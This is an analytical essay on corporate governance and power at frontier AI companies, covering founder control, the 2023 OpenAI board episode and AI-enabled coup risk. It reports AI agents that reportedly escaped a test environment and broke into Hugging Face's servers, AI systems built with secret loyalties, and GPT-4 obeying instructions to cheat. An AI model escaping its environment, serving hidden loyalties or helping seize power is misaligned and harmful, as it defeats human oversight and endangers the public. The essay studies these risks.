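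Zhu and Chen measured narcissism with photographs, press releases and relative pay, and indexes of this kind have often proved unreliable. A company that seeks publicity might recruit directors from other companies that seek publicity, and both sides would then score high whatever their personalities. This explains the link with the chief executive's power less easily, though powerful chief executives may work for more successful companies.

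Narcissistic chief executives may also be able to influence directors they did not choose. Christopher Tuggle and colleagues studied board transcripts from 88 listed US companies with 197 chief executives between 1994 and 2015, according to PsyPost. The Strategic Management Society reports that narcissistic chief executives kept the discussion of risk positive, which let them put more money into risky strategies. Directors can still refuse in these cases, but they hear fewer reasons to do so.

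### How often investors replace founders

Founders appoint themselves, so the first people who can refuse to work with them are co-founders and early employees. A quarter of companies with venture capital lose a co-founder within four years (Walker, 2025, *Three Common Myths About Founders in VC-Backed Startups*). The rate may now be falling slightly. Among 18,920 start-ups that began with two founders, the newest had somewhat fewer departures (Walker, 2026, *Cofounder Breakup Rates May Be Slightly Declining*).

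These departures are poor evidence of whether co-founders filter out callous people. If one founder bullies the other, the victim may well be the one who leaves, and the bully then runs the company alone.

Investors can do more, because they often get seats on the board in return for their money. In *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011), an analysis of 212 American start-ups, half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old, and fewer than a quarter led their company when it first sold shares to the public. In *When Founders are Replaced* (Wasserman, 2012), it took slightly longer, a little over four years, for half of the founders to be replaced, and the board initiated 73% of the changes. If that percentage applies to the first four years, boards removed more than a third of founders in that time.

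*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) reports a much lower figure. Only about 15% of its 11,929 companies replaced a founder, and almost 40% of the replaced founders seem to have stayed on in another role. Many of the companies probably failed before anyone thought of replacing the founder, which would explain part of the difference.

Replacing a founder seems to help a company. Companies that replaced a founder did worse on average, but investors may have stepped in because those companies were already in trouble. Ewens and Marx therefore used changes in state laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. Where the laws became stricter, investors had fewer outside managers to choose from and replaced fewer founders. Comparing states and years with different laws, Ewens and Marx found that replacement made a stock market listing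 or an attractive sale more likely. The method assumes that the laws affected success only by changing how often founders were replaced, but stricter laws could also have made it harder to hire engineers.

None of this shows that investors remove founders for being callous. Wasserman found that founders were more likely to be replaced after finishing the product or raising more money, because the company had outgrown their skills. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) reports a similar pattern among 4,172 Danish start-ups, where the worst and the best performers were the most likely to replace their founders. Passing this test would depend on being able to manage, say, 200 people, not on being considerate.

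### Why investors gave up some of this power

Start-up investors depend on a few very large successes. Ewens and Marx cite research on more than 22,000 venture-backed start-ups. Of these, 75% ended up worth nothing, and 0.39% were sold or went public for at least $500 million.

Suppose a careful founder has a 50% chance of building a company worth $100 million, a reckless founder has a 2% chance of building one worth $5 billion, and either company is worth nothing if it fails. The careful founder's company is worth $50 million on average, and the reckless founder's is worth $100 million. An investor with money in a hundred companies should prefer the reckless founder, even though that founder's staff will lose their jobs 98% of the time.

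Founders who might build a giant company can therefore choose among investors, and many investors compete by leaving them in charge, for example by letting them keep the right to appoint most of the board. Such control rights, the legal powers to direct a company and to appoint or remove its head, matter more as founders sell shares. According to Walker, only one founding team in five still owns at least half of the company after its first large round of venture capital.

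In a study of fraud cases involving 614 US start-ups, which Epstein summarises in *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation*, fraud was more likely where founders had stronger control rights and investors owned less. Weak oversight may have made fraud easier, but founders with something to hide may also have bargained harder for control.

Wasserman's study of 6,130 American start-ups, *The throne vs. the kingdom*, found that companies were worth significantly less if the founder still controlled the board or was still chief executive. This may be partly because founders of the most promising companies raise more money and give up more control in exchange.

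### Shares with extra votes

Founders can also keep control after the company goes public. In a company with dual-class shares, the public buys shares with one vote each, while the founder holds shares with more votes, usually ten. A founder with ten-vote shares needs to own just over 9% of the company to outvote everyone else. With twenty votes a share, 5% is enough.

StubHub, a ticket resale company, is an extreme case of founder control. It ousted its co-founder Eric Baker about twenty years ago, but he was chief executive when it listed in September 2025. His shares carried 100 votes each, according to Renaissance Capital (2025), a firm that tracks new stock market listings. He owned 11% of the company but had nearly 90% of the votes, so other shareholders cannot vote him out.

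This arrangement used to be rare in technology. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts how many companies had dual-class shares when they first listed in the United States:

| Year | Technology companies | All companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3 of 61 (5%) | 12 of 173 (7%) |
| 2014 | 3 of 53 (6%) | 21 of 206 (10%) |
| 2021 | 56 of 121 (46%) | 103 of 311 (33%) |
| 2025 | 15 of 31 (48%) | 37 of 90 (41%) |

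The largest technology companies are the most likely to have dual-class shares, some of which carry extra votes. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that dual-class companies made up close to 95% of the value of technology listings in 2025. Private equity firms, which usually put hired managers in charge, are less keen on such shares. In a survey reported by Ervine (2026), only 12% of the companies that private equity firms had taken public had them. Nine out of ten of the companies with dual-class shares were founder-led.

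The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, argues that shares with extra votes can entrench managers and blind them to the need for change, according to The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026). The evidence for entrenchment is weaker than one might expect. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) compared 79 dual-class companies with similar single-class companies. The median chief executive lasted 6.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.3 years at the others, but most of the gap arose because the single-class companies were acquired more often. There was no significant difference in how often chief executives resigned or lost the job to someone else.

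Adams and Ferreira also found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer overall. Among companies still listed after seven years, 75% of founders who had been chief executive at the start still held the job at dual-class companies, compared with 67% at other companies.

Poor results put pressure on chief executives in both kinds of company. Aran and colleagues found that the 25% of companies with the worst share returns replaced their chief executives about twice as often as the 25% with the best. Companies also changed chief executives more often when their short-term debts grew faster than their cash, which suggests that lenders can put pressure on a founder even when shareholders cannot.

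Averages are a poor guide to what happens when a founder refuses to leave. A founder with most of the shareholder votes can usually replace the directors, so such founders generally step down only when they agree to. Many keep their influence afterwards, often by chairing the board, and a few return as chief executive. The need for their consent matters most when everyone else wants them to leave, which is rare.

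Shareholders know about the extra votes when they buy, and the returns have given them some reason to accept this. In Ritter's figures for 1980 to 2024, technology companies with dual-class shares beat the market by an average of 13.8% in their first three years, while those with ordinary shares lagged it by 15.4%. But according to MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs*, 79% of large dual-class companies fell more than 70% from their peak, compared with 50% of similar companies with ordinary shares. Shareholders who lose faith in a founder can sell, but the founder stays in charge.

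### Whether investors punish dark traits

Hedge funds should be a good place to test whether investors drive out callous people, because they publish each manager's performance and clients can move their money. In *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (2017), Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner rated the dark triad traits of 101 managers from their nonverbal behaviour in videotaped interviews, then compared the ratings with the managers' investment returns over ten years.

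The managers' funds returned an average of 7.27% a year between 2005 and 2015, but those run by managers high in psychopathy returned 0.88 percentage points less, according to Fortune (2017). Financial Advisor reports that more narcissistic managers had mediocre and more volatile returns. So ruthlessness did not make clients richer, contrary to a common belief about finance.

But the more psychopathic managers still had funds to run, because a gap of 0.88 percentage points a year is very hard to detect, even for experienced clients. Most of the money came from institutions such as insurers and pension funds, according to The Psychologist. Over ten years, $1 million would grow to about $2.02 million at the average rate and $1.86 million at the lower one. If a fund's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a client would need about 500 years of results to be reasonably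 sure that the gap was not bad luck.

The study included only managers who were still in business, so it would have missed any whose clients had already left. Nonverbal behaviour in an interview is also only a rough measure of conscience. Even so, if a dark trait costs investors so little in a business that measures results every month, investors are unlikely to detect it in a company whose products take five years to develop.

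### Whether weak governance or bad character comes first

*Psychopaths in the C-Suite* (WU Vienna, 2022) describes a study by Günter Stahl, Milda Zilinskaite and Stephan Döring of six chief executives of American, German and Italian companies who were involved in major wrongdoing. Courts had convicted five of them. As a group, they scored above the population average on the PCL-R but below the threshold for psychopathy. The researchers saw Machiavellian tendencies in all six and strong narcissism in two.

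The researchers also looked at the companies before and at the start of each chief executive's term, and found poor internal controls, bad incentives, missing rules of conduct and strong pressure on senior managers to conform. According to WU Vienna, they concluded that weak controls encouraged the chief executives' dark tendencies, which then weakened the controls further.

Weak governance seems to have come first in most of these cases, but that does not show it was the main cause. A company with poor controls may also be more likely to choose or attract a manipulative chief executive. One of the six founded his company, so he cannot have inherited weak governance from earlier management.

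The larger problem is that all six companies ended in scandal. Many companies have weak controls and no scandal, and without studying some of them, researchers can't tell how much difference the chief executive's character made. The researchers found no sign of dark behaviour in the six men's childhoods and took this as evidence against a personality disorder, but records of executives' childhood behaviour are usually thin.

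### Whether business is the harder test

There is a good case that business tests character more severely than politics does. Ministers who privately distrust their leader can act only if enough others join them, but an employee who distrusts the boss can resign, and a customer can switch to a rival, without anyone else's support or a four-year wait for an election. A politician who mistreats the minority can still govern with the support of the majority, whereas a company that loses 40% of its customers may be bankrupt within months.

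Failure is also common, with 75% of start-ups ending up worth nothing. A founder who drives away the engineers has no army or tax revenue to fall back on. Someone whose staff, customers and investors have willingly stayed for twenty years has therefore passed thousands of small tests, since those people could have left at any point with little harm to themselves.

The main weakness of this argument is that most of the people who test business leaders judge them by results. A customer who buys accounting software learns whether it works, but almost nothing about how the founder treats the people who wrote it. If three-quarters of start-ups fail because of bad products or bad timing, and callous founders are as likely as others to fail for these reasons, they will make up the same share of the survivors as of the original group.

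Employees know how the founder treats people and can leave, but leaving doesn't remove the founder. A struggling company may not survive losing its best engineer, but a famous one can choose among thousands of applicants. Its staff also have more to lose, because the shares they would give up by leaving may be worth more than several years' pay. The threat to leave is therefore strongest while the company is small and weakens as the founder becomes more powerful.

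Customers, staff and investors may also all gain from a decision that harms someone else. If a factory saves money by polluting a river, its prices can fall while wages and profits rise, and the people downstream cannot refuse. Regulators are the main limit on such a company, and they usually judge particular acts rather than the person in charge. Banking is a partial exception, since regulators in Britain and some other countries must approve a bank's chief executive in advance and consider honesty as well as competence.

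Even a customer who knew the founder well would have little reason to ask how they would use much greater power. A customer with a one-year contract for accounting software only needs the company to behave acceptably for that year, and can go elsewhere if it doesn't. As with the prime minister whose colleagues could rebel, even twenty years of renewed contracts are little evidence of how the founder would treat people who couldn't leave.

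## Who controls frontier AI and what tests they passed

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, differ in how easy it is to dismiss their leaders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director who opposes him. Sam Altman had no such votes at OpenAI, and the board dismissed him in November 2023, but he was chief executive again within five days.

Company filings and news reports show who has the legal power to dismiss each leader and whether anyone has used it. They are no basis for judging a leader's personality, for the same reasons that led psychiatrists to adopt the Goldwater rule. The position in December 2026 was roughly as follows:

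| Company and head | Founder or hired | Votes | Who can dismiss the head | Use of that power so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Sam Altman | Co-founder | No control. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. | The board | The board dismissed him in 2023, and he returned within five days |
| Anthropic: Dario Amodei | Co-founder | One of seven founders who together direct 50.1% of most shareholder votes | The board. A trust can elect most of its members. | None known |
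| Google: Sundar Pichai | Hired | Few. Google's two founders hold just over half. | The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company | None known |
| Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis | Co-founder of DeepMind, now part of Google | Few | Google's management | None known |
| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | Co-founder | More than half | The board, whose members he can replace | None known |
| SpaceX, including xAI: Elon Musk | Founder | Controls the class of shares with extra votes | Only the holders of that class, so in effect Musk himself | None known at SpaceX |
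| Alibaba: Eddie Wu | Co-founder | Few. A group of senior managers nominates most directors. | The board | None known against Wu |

### Meta, SpaceX and Google

Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares but controls more than half of the votes, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). By one tally, about two-thirds of non-insider votes in 2019 supported a proposal for an independent chair, but it failed, and Zuckerberg remained both chairman and chief executive. Advertisers, users and staff can still leave Meta, but they can't replace him.

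SpaceX took over Musk's AI company, xAI, a few months before listing in June 2026. Musk got shares with extra votes before the listing. Under SpaceX's listing documents, only the holders of those shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman. He controls that class, so the board cannot dismiss him on its own. He has lost senior posts at two other companies, where he did not have a majority of the votes. In 2000, the board of X.com, which later became PayPal, replaced him as chief executive while he was travelling, after several senior colleagues turned against him. In 2018, US regulators accused him of misleading investors with a post about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the charge, paying $20 million and giving up Tesla's chairmanship for three years. A jury later cleared him in a related lawsuit by investors.

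Google has a hired chief executive, but its founders can still decide who holds the job. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, according to its annual filings. Pichai joined Google in 2004 and became its chief executive in 2015, so the founders had eleven years to watch him work. Mukunda would call him a filtered leader, though the two founders' opinions could outweigh everyone else's in the selection.

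Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years after the sale negotiating for more independence, but that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Hassabis therefore has a boss who can dismiss him, unlike most founders of successful AI companies.

### Alibaba's partners and the Chinese government

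Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, comes closest to requiring future leaders to win their colleagues' votes. According to its annual reports, a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership can nominate a majority of the directors. To join, a manager normally needs at least five years of service and the votes of three-quarters of the existing partners. Wu, who helped start Alibaba in 1999, became chief executive in 2023, when Daniel Zhang stepped down.

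The partners probably know a candidate far better than an outside director would after a few interviews. But they choose their own successors, so if the current partners cared only about results, the next ones probably would too.

The Chinese government can also block a business leader's plans. In October 2020, Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, publicly criticised financial regulators. Within two weeks, the authorities stopped Ant Group, a finance company he controlled, from listing its shares. The Shanghai stock exchange cited regulatory changes, but many observers thought the government was punishing Ma for his criticism. He gave up control of Ant in 2023. A government with this power could restrain a callous executive, but it could also silence a considerate one who criticised it.

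### How OpenAI's board removed its chief executive

OpenAI is the clearest test of these arrangements because its board used its power. A nonprofit controlled the company in 2023, and the directors did not answer to shareholders. Confino (2023) reported that even Microsoft, which was backing OpenAI with billions of dollars, could not tell the board what to do.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

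Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the decision, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had first chosen to replace Altman. Investors also pressed for his return. Altman came back after five days, and only D'Angelo stayed on the board of the four directors who had dismissed him.

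The directors explained their decision more fully in May 2026, when they testified in a lawsuit by Musk. He helped found OpenAI and accuses its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose, while OpenAI says he is trying to harm a competitor. Toner attributed the decision to "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, and said it began when Sutskever confided some of his concerns, according to Newsday. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about those concerns for about a year. Directors and executives also said Altman resisted the board's oversight and was dishonest with senior colleagues.

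Altman denied this under oath. He said he had not been trying to deceive the board, blamed "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also described himself as honest and trustworthy. California Insider reported that he said he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer questioned him about his conditions for returning, which included the old board's departure and a new board vetted with Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's approval.

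The law firm WilmerHale conducted an outside review of Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The review found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

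The review is useful because the lawyers saw evidence that the public has not. But the committee that hired them consisted of two directors who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. The review's conclusion also does not settle the main factual question, whether Altman misled the board, because a board can also lose trust in a chief executive by misunderstanding him.

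### How much the later testimony adds

Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, sowed distrust among executives and at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Musk's lawyer named Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as four witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice reports that Altman said he was unaware of their testimony but did not agree.

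Similar complaints from four people under oath are substantial evidence, and two of the four had worked with Altman every day. But their accounts were not independent. Sutskever took his concerns to the directors, and some of his material came from Murati, so a mistake by one of them could have spread to the rest. They may also have reasons to be biased, since Murati and Sutskever have started AI companies after leaving OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned, but Altman has at least as much reason to defend his own version.

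### Whether the staff vouched for Altman

One reading of the episode is that Altman passed a test of character. About nine in ten of his employees wanted him back, though they could have stayed silent or looked for work elsewhere, and the talented engineers among them had many options. On this view, a small board misjudged him, and a large group with much more experience of his leadership corrected the mistake.

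The other reading is that people with money at stake overrode the board. Employees held shares, and investors had been about to buy some of them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company had collapsed, the employees' shares might have become worthless. Microsoft stood to lose much of the value of its investment, although its job offers would have let it hire many of the staff.

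The letter can't settle whether the staff trusted Altman, because employees who doubted him but feared for the company would probably have signed it too. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the staff trusted him or doubted him. If 95% of employees would sign if they trusted him, and 90% would sign if they doubted him but feared for the company, one signature raises the chance that they trusted him from 50% to about 51%. If only 30% of doubters would sign, the chance rises to 76%. Hundreds more signatures add little if the same fear affected everyone.

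Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter despite having serious complaints about Altman's truthfulness, so a signature did not always mean trust. They could reasonably have thought that losing him so suddenly would do more harm than keeping him. Most of the other signatories had probably seen much less of him. The directors had also given them almost nothing specific to weigh against the danger to their jobs, and their signatures were not secret.

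The second reading is therefore a better fit for how the decision was reversed, though many employees may have admired Altman sincerely. This does not mean the directors were right about him. They had the legal power to dismiss him but lacked the support of the executives, staff and investors whose cooperation they needed. Altman had that support, so in this respect he passed something close to a political test. Workplace research suggests that people can build alliances whether or not they treat others well. The staff's threat worked only because OpenAI needed them, which may change if AI can do more of their work.

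### Who could dismiss Altman now

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, although it then owned only 26% of the shares. Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%.

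OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the nonprofit foundation's sole authority to appoint the company's directors and its power to remove them, so the foundation's power does not depend only on the company's goodwill. Delaware's attorney general also negotiated terms. When deciding safety and security issues, directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests, and a foundation committee can halt the release of a model.

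The committee seems to have used some of this authority to delay model releases, which is a real restraint on a chief executive. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites testimony about the delays from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter.

The foundation is only a partly separate check on the company. Its board has eight members, including Altman, and under the original arrangement all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. That arrangement required a second director to give up a company vote within a year. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the two boards as virtually identical and says the foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. OpenAI describes the other seven directors as independent, and they could outvote him.

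The agreement could also change. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it because the structure made it hard to list on the stock market.

OpenAI's current directors have the legal power to fire the CEO, as the 2023 board did. But they know that most of that board's members lost their seats within a week, and D'Angelo is the only current director who served on it. They may therefore need a much stronger case, or much more support among the staff, before they try.

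### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees often learn about problems before directors do, so a board depends partly on whether staff feel free to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give more specific reasons.

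Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the three researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

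Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the researchers broke a policy. OpenAI has to protect secrets, including some that would help an attacker, and employees' good motives do not entitle them to share everything. But the researchers also wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who do not know exactly what they are allowed to share may decide to say nothing to an outside evaluator.

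The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which have the authority to ask for evidence the public lacks. The groups can judge that evidence fairly only if both employees and management tell them what happened.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has tried to let people with no financial stake in the company choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees hold a special class of shares and elect a growing number of directors. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public.

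Four of the trust's five seats had trustees in late October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Weinberg and Pau report that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but get no shares.

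This removes one of the pressures OpenAI's staff faced in 2023, because the trustees would not lose a fortune if a dismissal lowered the share price. They still have to learn about a problem before they can act on it. They often attend board meetings, but they are not employees, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. To remove the chief executive, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected.

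The trust has been slow to use even its power to appoint directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, a director resigned in May 2026 and the trust had not filled the seat by early October. For about five months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, although the trust had the right to choose a majority. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal.

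Trustees may also have reasons to stay on good terms with management. Weinberg and Pau report that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hoped for such a job would have a reason to avoid conflict, and a ban on owning shares does not remove that reason. Cuéllar's move does not mean he was lenient as a trustee.

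The founders gained a separate power when Anthropic went public in November 2026. They jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to use it. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, are two of the seven, so they need the agreement of two more. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of public shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

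Amodei therefore faces a small coalition test that Zuckerberg does not. The other founders know him well and can refuse to vote with him, but they are few, they chose to work together, and they have similar interests. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the $83 price Anthropic (2026) announced for the offering. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

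Buyers of Anthropic's public shares can't change the result of most votes. The company's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and this arrangement could protect costly safety work from shareholders who want quicker profits. It could equally protect the founders if they were wrong about what was safe.

The trust may also be unable to resist the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier made a similar criticism about shareholders. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has formally empowered the kind of alliance that reinstated Altman, in which a leader's allies and the staff prevailed over people the company had asked to be independent.

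There is no public record of Anthropic's trust trying to dismiss a chief executive, so nobody knows whether it could. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule on independent nominating committees, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

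### The White House accord's outside auditors

In September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Donald Trump. In December, Reuters reported that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are settled.

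Auditors examine a company's controls rather than its executives' character. They might check whether the company tests its models before release, whether it keeps records of incidents, or whether one person can switch off a safeguard. These questions have clearer answers than whether a chief executive cares about other people.

But an auditor can only report a problem. Zuckerberg could still outvote Meta's other shareholders after a bad report, and Anthropic's directors would have to decide how to respond to one. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, who may want to keep the work. A report would matter most if it reached people who could block the leader's decisions, such as OpenAI's safety committee or a regulator.

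### Officials who passed a political test

Governments can also gain control of AI by regulating the companies, giving them orders or building their own systems. The officials who would direct this have passed tests that founders have not. A US president has to win a national election and can serve only two terms, while Zuckerberg has led Meta since 2004 and has no term limit. Congress and the courts can also block a president's actions between elections.

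The attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected statewide, obtained the terms that keep the foundation in charge of OpenAI. They had no shares in the company, and their jobs did not depend on Altman.

Appointed officials pass a narrower test. Bernanke needed a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation to chair the Federal Reserve, and Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI director, needed both to lead the National Security Agency. Chinese officials also need political support, but mainly from their superiors in the Communist Party.

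An official's political record is weak evidence of how they would use AI. The evidence on coalition-building does not show that elections reliably keep out callous people. Voters also choose a president or an attorney general for many reasons, most of them unrelated to AI.

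## Whether AI makes a leader's character matter more

Prime ministers, founders and dictators all need other people to carry out their decisions, and those people can sometimes refuse. AI could weaken this check by doing their work instead. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this concern in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. According to *What is malevolence?*, people with strong dark traits could well be among those who control the most powerful AI. Together, the argument is:

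1. Seizing or abusing great power has needed the cooperation of many people.
2. Because those people can refuse, some dangerous leaders never gain power and others have to hold back.
3. AI systems could do the same work without refusing.
4. Some of the people who control those systems will have strong dark traits, and will use unchecked power worse than others would.

If all four premises are true, whoever controls the most capable AI will face weaker checks than earlier leaders did, and more will depend on that person's character.

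### How many people a leader still needs

Historically, leaders have mostly needed many people to carry out their plans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could slowly reduce human influence, points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. A leader who could use AI instead would not have to persuade so many people that the work was acceptable.

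Some coups have needed far fewer people, though. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. AI might replace the battalions, but the plotters would still need everyone else to stand aside.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could gain this kind of power. Military AI systems might obey one official rather than the law. Someone at an AI company might build secret loyalties into systems that governments later use. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

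Leaders of AI companies would still depend on others, but this dependence limits what a company can build next more than what it can do with the systems it already has. An AI company needs chips that other companies make, a great deal of electricity, engineers to keep everything running, and a government that lets it operate. Once sold, however, chips keep working even if their maker regrets the sale, and the maker usually can't see what the buyer uses them for.

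Governments are a stronger check on a company because they have courts and police, but they can also be the source of the danger. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War had a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A company and a government can restrain each other while they disagree, but not if they want the same thing or the same few people direct both.

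Rival companies could also limit anyone who tried to use AI to take over, as long as their own systems were nearly as good. 80,000 Hours lists competition as one of the forces that could keep power spread out, and expects people who are powerful now to fight hard to keep their power. How much rivals help depends on how quickly they can catch up. Suppose they are three months behind when the leading company's AI starts to do research ten times as fast as people can. By the time the rivals reach the same point, the leader will have made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old rate.

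### What refusal achieves

The second premise combines two claims, one better supported than the other. People's ability to refuse seems to restrain leaders who depend on them, but it does not reliably keep callous people out of power. Disagreeable students in Anderson's research ended up with about as much power as everyone else, and Stalin's colleagues kept him in his post after Lenin warned them about him. If refusal rarely kept such people out before AI, the main loss from AI would be the restraint on leaders already in power.

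Even a small chance of refusal can restrain a leader whose plan needs many people. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of refusing and exposing the plan. If it needs 50 people, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only three people, the chance is 73%. Real plotters with large groups have better odds than this because they choose people they trust, and because people are less likely to refuse when they see others obeying. But three reliable people are still much easier to find than 50.

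### Whether AI systems would refuse

Experiments can partly test whether AI would be more obedient than the people it replaces. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people write instructions for someone else to report die rolls or income on their behalf. Reporting higher rolls earned more money, and under-reporting income saved tax. Other people and AI models then carried out the instructions, and the human agents could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted.

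| Task | Human agents who obeyed an instruction to cheat fully | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Reporting income for tax | 26% | 61% |

The figures come from the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. Most of the people refused to cheat for a stranger, but they had little to lose by refusing. An employee or a soldier would have more to fear and might obey more often. GPT-4 is also an old model, although three models that were newer at the time gave similar results. The best safeguard the researchers tried was an explicit ban on cheating in the user's own instructions, but a user who wants to cheat will not add one.

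Some companies now train their models to refuse to help with power grabs. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic makes the request. The most flagrant attempts are on a short list of things Claude should never assist with. In other cases, it should judge whether the person is gaining power by a fair process, can be held to account, and is acting openly.

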